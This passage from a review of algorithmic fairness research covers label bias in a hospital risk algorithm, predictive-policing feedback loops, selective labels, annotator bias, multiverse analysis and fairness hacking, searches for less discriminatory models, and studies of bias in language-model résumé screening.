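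This impossibility differs from the one in the COMPAS dispute, where every metric had a value and the values conflicted, because many of the metrics here have no defined value until someone puts the model to a particular use. Anthis and colleagues still recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, setting standards for what developers are responsible for, and testing repeatedly with the people affected. If the retail chain asks a language model to rank its 400 applicants, it again has two groups, a selection rate for each and, a year later, managers' ratings to compare with the results.

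## Studies of datasets and labels

Real records, unlike the labels on Hedden's coins, depend on choices about what to record, whom to record it about, and which recorded quantity to treat as the outcome. Researchers can compare the records with a better measure of the same thing to test whether these choices contribute to unequal results.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The clearest test of this kind concerns a commercial algorithm that US hospitals use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and patients' medical records, all of which outsiders rarely see together. The sample covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients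 at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors coded diagnoses did not fully explain the gap. The program did not use race as an input.

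The cause was the target variable, which was a patient's medical spending in the following year. The developer had trained the program to predict spending, assuming that the sickest people cost the most. They usually do, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of cover can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other reasons, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of medicine, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

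The program predicted spending well. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. The program was therefore close to calibrated for cost, and calibration is the only standard criterion that Hedden thinks fairness might require. But the program was badly miscalibrated for illness. An auditor who checked the scores only against cost, the program's own label, would have found almost nothing wrong.

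Two results from the study are easy to confuse. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This shows how large the disparity was, but no hospital could carry out the swap, because it uses illness counts that nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models on the same records, changing only the label:

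| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Only the label changed, so it accounts for the near doubling from 14.1% to 26.7%, which strongly supports the causal claim. The table also shows that a model that predicts illness finds fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters if the programme exists partly to save money. The hospital has to decide what the programme is for, since it cannot work that out from the data.

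After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The analysis covered only whom the program would select, so it does not show whether anyone's health improved.

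### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, offer terms for describing this kind of failure. A *construct* is something nobody can observe directly, such as the need for care, the risk of reoffending or the quality of a teacher. People infer it from what they can observe, and every such inference relies on assumptions. *Construct validity* is how well the measurement captures the construct.

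A measurement should also be *reliable*, meaning that it gives similar results when the thing measured has not changed. A model that inferred teaching quality from pupils' test results gave one New York teacher with 26 years' experience 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. The UK's Universal Credit system was unreliable in a less obvious way, because it added up a claimant's wages over a fixed one-month window. A person who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could seem to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. If the developers had moved the window by a few days and compared the results, they could have discovered the problem before it hurt anyone.

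Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Sicker people do tend to cost more. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | Cost reflects access to care as well as illness. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? | A teacher with excellent reviews received a low score. |
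| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Only 18% of patients flagged by cost were Black, despite Black Americans' worse average health. |
| Predictive | Does it match related facts outside the model? | Patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy. |
| Hypothesis | Does it support sensible theories about the concept? | Wildly unstable scores would support few theories of good teaching. |
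| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Selecting by cost steers help away from patients who already receive less care. |

Convergent validity can be misleading when two tools share the same flaw. COMPAS counts new arrests rather than new crimes, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool trained on arrests, but this agreement would not show that either tool predicts new crimes accurately.

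The framework helps developers find a bad label but does not give them a perfect one. For example, counts of chronic illness depend on diagnosis, so patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. If Black patients are underdiagnosed, even the model that selected 26.7% probably understates their need.

### Arrest records and feedback loops

An arrest record depends on what the police did as well as on the person it describes. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, examined drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but police data showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-White, low-income areas as in other areas.

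Lum and Isaac then took an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold software for predicting where crime would occur, and ran it on Oakland's drug-crime records for each day of 2011. It would have directed extra policing at Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. They feared that the disparity would grow if police acted on such predictions, through a loop that Lum also sets out in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group:

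1. Police patrol some districts heavily and so record more of the crime there.
2. The software learns from these records that the same districts have the most crime.
3. It recommends them for extra patrols the next day.
4. Officers on those patrols notice offences that they would have missed elsewhere, and record them.
5. The software adds the new records to its data and predicts still more crime in the same places.

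To simulate the feedback loop, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crime wherever the algorithm sent patrols. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated crime in those places. The 20% was an assumption, and no officer acted on the predictions. The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not use any forecasts that PredPol had issued to police.

Critics also objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replies that drug crime was useful because a health survey provides an independent comparison. Lum adds that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or social settings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. The reply about location is only partly convincing, since a party may be far from a user's home. But the feedback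 loop does not depend on where people take drugs, because extra patrols would distort the records even if they were perfect at the start.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why a small difference can grow so large. Their model has one officer and two neighbourhoods. An urn contains balls that represent recorded crimes, with a different colour for each neighbourhood. Every day someone draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of that colour goes in.

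Suppose a visit to neighbourhood A uncovers a crime 10% of the time and a visit to neighbourhood B 11% of the time. In the long run, the officer goes only to B. The two piles of balls grow like savings accounts with slightly different interest rates, and the account with the higher rate eventually holds nearly all the money. If visits to A and B uncover crime equally often, the split settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls, so the system never detects that the neighbourhoods are alike.

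Police also hear about crimes from residents, wherever officers happen to be. Let *w* be the weight of residents' reports in the data and 1 − *w* the weight of officers' discoveries. Let *d* and *r* be the rates of discovery and reporting in each neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues show that A's long-run share of patrols, *x*, is the solution between 0 and 1 that the process settles on:

(1 − w)(d_B − d_A)x² − [(1 − w)(d_B − d_A) + w(r_A + r_B)]x + w·r_A = 0

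If both rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, A has 10/21 of the crime, or 47.6%, and should receive the same share of patrols. The equation gives these results:

| Weight of residents' reports | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 10% | 37.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% |
| 100% | 47.6% |

Reports reduce the distortion but do not eliminate it, although in this example it becomes almost negligible once reports supply half the data. The loop should therefore be most dangerous for offences that police mainly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and much weaker for burglary. Ensign and colleagues also show that a department can prevent the runaway effect by changing which discoveries it feeds back into the software.

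The main field experiment, *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), fits this pattern. It covered a total of 510 days of patrols in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers were randomly given a map of 20 target areas from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's target areas had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but also about twice as much crime, and arrests per crime were no higher.

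Brantingham and Mohler helped found PredPol, which could have biased their analysis, although random assignment gives some protection against this. A more important limit is that they compared the software with analysts, who may have had the same biases. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether arrests were biased under both conditions. Switching between the two daily also makes the experiment a poor test of slow feedback, because any drift that built up in the crime records over months would affect both the software days and the analyst days.

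In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) studied this longer-term drift by simulating 300 days of patrols with crime records from Baltimore. They compared PredPol's method with simpler maps of crime hot spots, and both produced feedback loops. PredPol divided patrols most equally between Black and White neighbourhoods in five of eight set-ups, but its bias grew faster. In some cases the drift was towards White neighbourhoods. A feedback loop amplifies whatever pattern is in a city's records, so its direction has to be checked in each city.

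Relying on victims' reports can also skew crime predictions. Semsar and colleagues describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom went to the police.

### Missing outcomes

Some records contain no outcome for the people an institution turned down. A court, for example, can learn whether a defendant would have missed a hearing only if the judge releases that person. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It still hampers evaluation. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes how the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

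The retail chain also has no outcomes for the 230 applicants it rejected. If it hires everyone its screen advances, it can eventually calculate selection rates and predictive values, but not false positive or false negative rates, which require those missing outcomes.

Some analysts ignore missing outcomes and treat people with known outcomes as if they were the whole population. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova warn in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) that this can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proposes using a second model to fill in the missing outcomes, though the result then depends on that model's accuracy. The paper also distinguishes outcomes that are hidden, such as whether a pedestrian whom police did not search had a weapon, from outcomes that never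 happen, such as repayment or default on a loan that was refused.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained on prejudiced decisions can reverse the prejudice instead of copying it. Suppose half the people in each of two groups look nervous and half look calm. In both groups, 30% of nervous people and 10% of calm people carry contraband, so the overall rate is 20%. Officers can see who is nervous but don't record it. They search only nervous people in group 1 and, out of prejudice, everyone in group 2.

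| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True share carrying contraband | 20% | 20% |
| Share searched | 50% | 100% |
| Share of searches that find contraband | 30% | 20% |

A model trained on the search results will rate group 1 as the greater risk, so it favours group 2, which officers treated worse. But a model trained to predict whom officers would search will rate group 2 at 100% and group 1 at 50%, reproducing the officers' prejudice. A model will also reproduce it if the analyst assumes that everyone the police did not search was innocent.

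The same logic applies to hiring. If managers hire only outstanding applicants from group B, the employees from that group will have excellent records. But Rambachan and Roth's reversal holds only if the outcome itself is recorded correctly. It would fail if officers planted evidence on one group, and it may fail at the retail chain, where the managers who hire the staff also rate them.

Evidence from courts suggests that missing outcomes and skewed inputs can do serious harm. Bail judges in New York City receive cases more or less at random, and some are much more lenient than others. Comparing these judges lets researchers estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) used this approach and found that an algorithm that did not use race would still release White defendants at a rate 8 percentage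 points higher than Black defendants with identical potential for misconduct.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), Arnold and colleagues removed the differences in inputs between defendants with the same potential outcomes and corrected for the missing data. The new algorithms eliminated this form of discrimination and were also more accurate. There was no trade-off between fairness and accuracy because a fault in the data had reduced both. Few employers or lenders assign applicants to decision-makers at random, so this method would be hard to use elsewhere.

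### Who is in the sample

A dataset with accurate labels can still underrepresent some groups. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) found that about 80% of the faces in one standard benchmark and 86% in another were light-skinned, so a program could score well overall while often failing on dark-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs' highest error rates were 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

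The study showed that the disparity existed but could not show why, because the vendors had not published their training data. Those programs are long out of date, and guessing a person's gender is a different task from recognising who the person is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. When comparing two photographs, many algorithms wrongly matched two different Asian or African American people 10 to 100 times as often as two different White people. Several algorithms from Asian developers had no gap between Asian and White faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. Results varied greatly between algorithms, so no single figure describes the technology.

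### Who applies the labels

Some tasks, such as detecting offensive posts, have no later outcome to use as a label, so an annotator's opinion becomes the label. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. In an experiment, they also told some annotators a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race, and these annotators were less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. The tweets were the same, so the instructions must have changed the labels.

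In a later study, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less toxic and posts in African American English as more toxic. Datasets often keep only the majority's answer, which hides such disagreements. If four in five annotators don't speak a dialect, their misreading of a post can become its label even when every annotator who speaks the dialect disagrees.

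The wording of the question also affects the label. *Judging facts, judging norms*, a 2023 study, compares asking people whether an item has a factual feature, such as whether a post contains an insult, with asking whether it breaks a rule. People are often more lenient when they know they are judging a violation, so a model trained on the factual answers can apply the rule more harshly than people would. The study notes that courts similarly move from a factual prediction about reoffending to a judgment about bail or sentencing.

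Developers use automatic filters to sort much of the text used to train language models. Dodge and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a large collection of web pages from which its creators had removed any page containing a word on a banned list. The filter removed about 42% of documents in African American English, compared with about 6% in English associated with White Americans. These figures do not show how a model trained on the remaining text treats people. Few leading developers disclose enough about their training text for outsiders to repeat this analysis for current models.

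### Faults in the research datasets

Fairness researchers depend on a small number of free datasets with similar faults. One of the most popular, Adult, contains US census data from 1994 and is used to train models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, point out that this cut-off was at about the 88th percentile of income for Black Americans and the 89th for women, so a model that predicted that no woman earned over $50,000 would be right for nearly nine in ten women. When they moved the cut-off, both the measured disparities and the apparent benefit of methods for reducing them changed. They also built replacement datasets from newer census surveys.

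COMPAS data have become another standard benchmark. Bao and colleagues (2021) object in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers use them to rank algorithms without considering how courts work or how poorly arrests measure crime. The data also lack much of what determines whether a sentence or bail decision is fair, so a better benchmark score gives little reason to expect fairer court decisions.

Researchers can also introduce faults when they prepare the data. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) reviewed 280 experiments in 142 publications and found that some protected traits seldom appeared, that researchers commonly dropped minority groups during processing, and that many papers did not explain their processing clearly. A method that performs well in this literature may therefore never have been tested on the small groups for which it is most likely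 to fail.

### What more data can fix

The slogan "biased data in, biased decisions out" is a poor guide to remedies. When a group is missing from a dataset or rare in it, collecting more records from that group often helps. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric based on learning curves, which show how a model's performance changes as its training data grow. If performance is still improving for one group but has levelled off for another, the developer has a reason to look for more records from the first group.

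Solving the selective labels problem requires outcome data on people who would normally be rejected or detained. Researchers could study a million released defendants and still learn little about those whom every judge would detain. The retail chain could learn about its false negatives by hiring a few applicants at random from below the threshold, at the risk of some poor hires, but a court can't so easily release people it considers dangerous as an experiment.

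When the label is wrong, more records only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. The manufacturer of the health program found the same bias in 3.7 million patients that Obermeyer and colleagues had found in about 50,000. Repairing it required only a new label, built from information the manufacturer already had.

Giving a model more facts about each person can make it worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a developer should give a model every available fact and let it discard the useless ones. Suppose 10% of people commit an offence in each of two equally large districts, but police arrest 60% of offenders in one and 20% in the other. The arrest rates are then 6% and 2%. A model without addresses gives everyone a risk of 4%, and so treats the districts alike. If the developer adds addresses, the model predicts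 arrests more accurately but offending less accurately. Any test that uses arrests as the outcome will count this change as an improvement.

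## Computational experiments on design choices

After settling the data and the label, a developer still has to make dozens of choices, including whether to include addresses, whether to sort ages into bands, what type of model to train, which records to set aside for testing and where to put the cut-off. Developers make many of them out of habit. Researchers can find out how much these choices matter by building the same system in many different ways from the same records and comparing the disparities.

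### One dataset, 61,440 models

*One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) examines design choices using *multiverse analysis*, a method psychologists developed after many findings in their field failed to replicate. An analyst who cleans and studies a dataset makes a long series of choices, and readers usually see only the result of one combination. In a multiverse analysis, the analyst tries every combination and reports all the results.

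The task was to predict whether a person has public health insurance. The records came from US census surveys of people under 65 with incomes below $30,000, in one of the datasets that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. The analysis had six steps:

1. List the decisions involved in building the system, including those that developers usually make without thinking.
2. Write down the plausible options for each decision.
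3. Combine the options into a grid, in which each combination is a "universe".
4. Train and test a model in every universe.
5. Calculate each model's performance and its score on a fairness metric.
6. Estimate how much of the variation in fairness each decision explains, and look closely at the most influential ones.

Simson and colleagues varied nine decisions:

| Decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Inputs to leave out | None, race, sex, or both |
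| Racial groups to drop from the training data | None, the smallest, the two smallest, all but the two largest, or "some other race" |
| Age | As recorded, or in one of three sets of bands |
| Income | As recorded, or in one of three sets of bands |
| Rescaling of numerical inputs | Yes or no |
| Coding of ordered categories | Two methods |
| Type of model | Four common types |
| Split between training and test data | Random, or balanced by outcome, by race, or by both |
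| Cut-off | A score of 0.5, or treat the lowest 10% or 25% of scores as "no coverage" |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 61,440 universes. The fairness metric was the *equalised odds difference*, which is the largest gap in either true positive rate or false positive rate between any two racial groups. A score of 0 means that both rates are the same for every group, and 1 is the worst possible score.

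The fairness scores ranged from 0 to 1 and were only weakly correlated with performance. The correlation was 0.192 with accuracy and 0.149 with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. Most models had similar F1 scores but very different fairness scores, which suggests that a developer could often reduce the measured disparity with little loss of performance. However, a model can score well on fairness and still perform badly. A model that gives everyone the same answer has equal error rates in every group, and at least one of the 61,440 models had an F1 score of 0, meaning that it correctly identified nobody with coverage.

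Three effects explained about 77% of the variation in fairness. How the researchers split the data accounted for 37.5%, the cut-off for 8.1%, and the interaction between the two for 31.3%. Every other decision or combination explained less than 1%. Removing race from the inputs, which gets far more attention in public debate, was not among the ten largest effects on its own.

### How much of the spread is noise?

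The split's large effect is odd, because the split mainly determines which people the developer tests the model on and should have little effect on how a finished model treats anyone. Even more oddly, the 10% cut-off produced the least fair models when the researchers balanced the split by outcome, but the best average scores with every other kind of split.

Very small groups may explain much of this. The smallest racial group made up 0.01% of the data, so a test set of 30,000 people would contain about three of its members. Suppose only one of the three has public coverage, and the model correctly identifies 90% of covered people in every other group. The smallest group's true positive rate is then 100% if the model is right about that one person and zero if it is wrong. Because the metric is the largest gap in this rate between any two groups, the score would be 0.1 in the first case and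 0.9 in the second, and who that person is depends on how the data are split.

Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random seeds and found a similar spread and a similar ranking of decisions. A single unusual data split is therefore unlikely to explain the results. But the same tiny groups were present each time, so the repeats can't show how much of the spread came from those groups.

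The general problem is well established. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that common summaries of group differences, including the largest gap, overstate the true differences on average. For one summary, the variance between groups, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' results

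The second term is never negative, and it grows as groups get smaller. In one simulation by Lum and colleagues, a model has a true accuracy of 80% for each of 100 groups of 50 people. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 28 percentage points between the highest and lowest measured group accuracy. They also tested a model on the Adult data, in which the smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set. The usual method indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age. After correcting for sampling error, they could no longer rule out that the true rates were equal.

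That is not evidence that the model was fair to the smallest groups. An auditor who excluded those groups would get a more stable result but learn nothing about their members.

The 0-to-1 spread is therefore weaker support for the causal claim than it first appears, because it shows that routine choices can change a fairness score enormously but not that they change people's treatment nearly as much.

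### Fairness hacking

In a second study, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated each finished model. They either kept racial groups separate or merged all minorities into one group, and either kept or excluded certain small groups. They also tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways of evaluating the same model.

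For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.80%, the best score was 0 and the worst was 1. One model with moderate variability scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under another.

Simson and colleagues call the deliberate use of this freedom *fairness hacking*, by analogy with "p-hacking", in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Other writers had used the term for switching between fairness metrics, but this experiment shows that a dishonest vendor can keep the same metric and still make a model look fairer, easily, by merging groups. Suppose a model finds 80% of qualified people in the majority, 85% in a minority with 1,000 qualified members and 40% in a minority with 100. The largest gap is 45 points. If the vendor merges the two minorities, their combined rate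 is 890 out of 1,100, or about 81%, and the gap falls to about one point.

Small groups probably inflate these results too, particularly when the test covers a single city. But a vendor can exploit a lucky fluctuation as easily as a real difference, so buyers can still be misled. Simson and colleagues suggest that buyers and others with a stake in the system ask for the full distribution of scores. Scoring an existing model in 28 ways takes little computation. Even the much larger analysis of design decisions need not take much, since analysing a random 1% of the universes identified nearly the same major influences as analysing the whole grid. Simson and colleagues also warn developers against simply choosing the universe with the best score, which would be another form of hacking.

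### Equally accurate models

The weak correlation between fairness and performance is an instance of *model multiplicity*, the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat people or groups differently. *Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) distinguishes two forms. In *predictive* multiplicity, the models make different predictions about some people. In *procedural* multiplicity, they reach the same predictions in different ways. For example, one credit model might rely on gender where another relies on income and tax payments.

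The retail chain's screen can illustrate the first form. It makes the right decision about 320 of its 400 applicants, or 80%. Suppose the vendor retrains it with slightly different inputs and gets a second screen:

| | First screen | Second screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 320 of 400 | 320 of 400 |
| Suitable applicants who advance | 120 | 120 |
| Group A advances | 100 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
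| Group B advances | 70 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| False negative rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 25% and 10% |
| False positive rate, A and B | 20% and 20% | 15% and 23% |

The chain would interview the same number of people and find the same number of good supervisors with either screen, but the first fails the four-fifths test and the second passes easily. If the vendor compared them only on accuracy, it would have no reason to prefer either and might never notice that it had made a choice. But the second screen lacks the equal error rates of the first. Multiplicity gives a developer room to reduce one disparity, but the theorem that came out of the COMPAS dispute still applies.

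At least ten people in group A would lose an interview if the chain switched. Black and colleagues argue that it is hard to justify a rejection as necessary when an equally good model would have accepted the applicant. They also describe a reply by the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to have an employer use one model over an equally accurate one. On that view, these applicants had no claim to the interviews, and the chain is free to choose the screen with the smaller gap.

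### The case for searching

In law, a *less discriminatory alternative* is a practice that serves the same purpose with a smaller disparity. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that because of multiplicity, developers should have to search for one. They say an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists, so it makes little sense to call a model "necessary" until someone has looked for an alternative. A rejected applicant usually lacks the data, money and expertise to search. The developer has all three and already trains and compares many models for accuracy, so comparing their selection rates as well would add little work.

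An independent monitor of Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, found models with less disparate impact and comparable performance, although its search covered only part of the development process. Lenders have searched for such alternatives for longer than most businesses. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), which draws on 35 interviews, found that lenders have basic anti-discrimination practices that other industries largely lack, but that their search methods vary widely.

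A developer who ignores disparities is unlikely to find a fair model by luck. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) took a set of about equally accurate models and found that models drawn at random were much less fair than the fairest in the set. The set included every possible way of classifying the people in the data, even ways that no ordinary training method would produce, so the gap is closer to an upper bound than to what a developer should expect.

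In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) searched only models that a lender could use. These were linear models, which add up weighted facts about an applicant and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off. Their method can search this class exhaustively, so when it finishes, it either finds the model with the smallest gap or proves that no linear model meets the lender's requirements.

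Gillis and colleagues also set a stricter standard than equal accuracy. They required the alternative model to do about as well as the original on wrongful denials and on wrongful approvals separately, because a lender can lose much more from a wrongful approval than from a wrongful denial. A lender that needs three good loans to cover the loss on one default, for example, should approve an applicant only if the chance of repayment is at least 75%.

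They ran 18 audits, covering three datasets, two types of original model and three sets of market conditions. Every audit found an alternative model with a smaller gap in wrongful denials, and in 15 of the 18 the improvement held up on new records. In one audit of credit data, the alternative model reduced the gap between people with short credit histories and everyone else from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points. It also made slightly fewer errors overall, with wrongful denials falling from 52.3% to 50.9% and wrongful approvals from 9.6% to 8.6%.

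Some of the other gains look suspiciously large. The German dataset has only 1,000 records, and the researchers used 200 of them for the search. In one audit, the original model denied 36.2% of the applicants who would have repaid, while the alternative model denied none of them. With 56 inputs and 200 people, a search can come close to memorising the answers.

### Limits on the search

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) use the problem of memorisation to argue that no purely numerical test can define a less discriminatory algorithm. Developers check for memorisation by testing a model on records they did not use to build it, but by the time a dispute reaches court, both sides may have seen all the records. A plaintiff could then propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone in the new data who applied.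 The rule would be perfectly accurate on the first set and have no disparity on the second, yet no lender could use it. A complicated model can do much the same thing less visibly. They therefore conclude that a court must ask whether an alternative could *reasonably* be expected to do as well on future applicants. By this standard, a simple model deserves more trust than a complicated one with the same measured accuracy and disparity.

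Laufer and colleagues give less weight to the objection that accuracy and equality inevitably conflict. When base rates differ, there is a ceiling on the accuracy of a screen that selects both groups at the same rate. In the retail chain's case, a perfect screen would advance 100 people from group A and 50 from group B. To equalise the rates, the chain would have to advance 50 unsuitable people from group B, reject 50 suitable people from group A, or combine the two. Each option produces 50 mistakes in 400 decisions, so the ceiling is 87.5% accuracy. The actual screen is only 80% accurate, so it is mathematically possible to match its accuracy with no gap in selection rates. Conflict is unavoidable only for models above the ceiling, and Laufer and colleagues think few real models are. Still, to construct the ideal screen directly, the chain would have to know in advance who would do well.

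A company might also argue that the search is too hard, which could reasonably excuse it for missing a tiny improvement but not a large one. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, so no known method is always fast. But they also proved that, given full information about the population, a fast method can come as close to the best model as one likes.

Laufer and colleagues retrained a model 100 times on random resamples of the data, kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates, and checked it on new records. On the Adult data, the gap shrank by about 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and 1.7 for logistic regression, which became less useful. It shrank by about one point for random forests, which became slightly more useful. On the German data, where the gap was already small, nothing changed significantly. The version they kept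 there had the smallest gap on new records less than 2% of the time, about as often as a version picked at random would. An honest developer will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves to be the fairest, and Laufer and colleagues advise against punishing companies for this.

Random retraining may also produce too narrow a range of models. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied, and simulated a programme with too few places for everyone who qualified. They generated hundreds of about equally accurate models by four methods, such as changing the inputs or shuffling the training data. For each model, they compared the number of chronic illnesses among the selected Black and White patients. A Black-to-White ratio above 1 suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to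 get in. The lowest ratio from any method was around 1.2, although it was possible to choose equally deserving patients with a ratio of about 0.9.

No hospital could pick that second group in advance, but the comparison shows how similar the models were. Any two of them gave a patient the same result about 95% of the time, and between 15% and 30% of qualified patients were not chosen by any model.

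A larger restriction is how researchers define the problem. Black and colleagues treat the choice of label as outside model multiplicity, and Laufer and colleagues hold the label fixed. In the hospital case, however, the large improvement came from changing the label, and anyone who insisted on equal accuracy in predicting cost would have rejected the new model. A developer who wants the biggest reduction in disparity may have to question the choice of label before searching for other models that predict it.

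### Language models as recruiters

An employer that uses a large language model to screen applicants does not control how the developer trained the model, but it chooses which model to use, how to word the request and what answers to allow. Experiments from 2026 suggest that each of these choices can change the result.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of applications that signalled different races or genders, using more than 24,000 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, favoured White candidates over Black candidates, and men over women by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black candidates, by 0.37 to 3.01 points. These newer models also either favoured women or favoured neither gender. An employer that updates its model could therefore reverse the direction of its hiring bias, and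 an audit of the old model may not apply to the new one.

The choices a model is given can affect the bias an experiment finds. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) gave models pairs of equally qualified candidates and either required them to pick one or allowed them to decline. The models picked women more often than men in both cases. For software engineering jobs, they favoured White over Black applicants when they could decline, but not when they had to choose.

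Asking a model to explain itself does not reliably reduce bias. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés that still contained subtle social and cultural clues. Average bias tended to rise when researchers asked for reasons, but it fell in some models, and the overall direction was not statistically significant. A model's size and family did not clearly predict its bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, however, found that gaps varied with scale and provider. The findings may differ because names and subtle clues trigger different associations.

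If ten employers each reject half of all applicants independently, about one applicant in a thousand is rejected by all ten, but if they all use the same model in the same way, half are. Using several models may not reduce this risk much. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that different language models have correlated biases, so some groups are rejected everywhere more often than others. In its tests, a model received a job description and two short profiles, and had to reply with only a name.

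### From test data to real applicants

None of these experiments involved real decisions about hiring, insurance or loans. This lets researchers change one thing at a time, but it also limits what can be concluded from the results. The multiverse analysis counted each combination equally, including some that few developers would choose. The spread of scores therefore shows what developers could produce, but is little evidence of what they usually produce.

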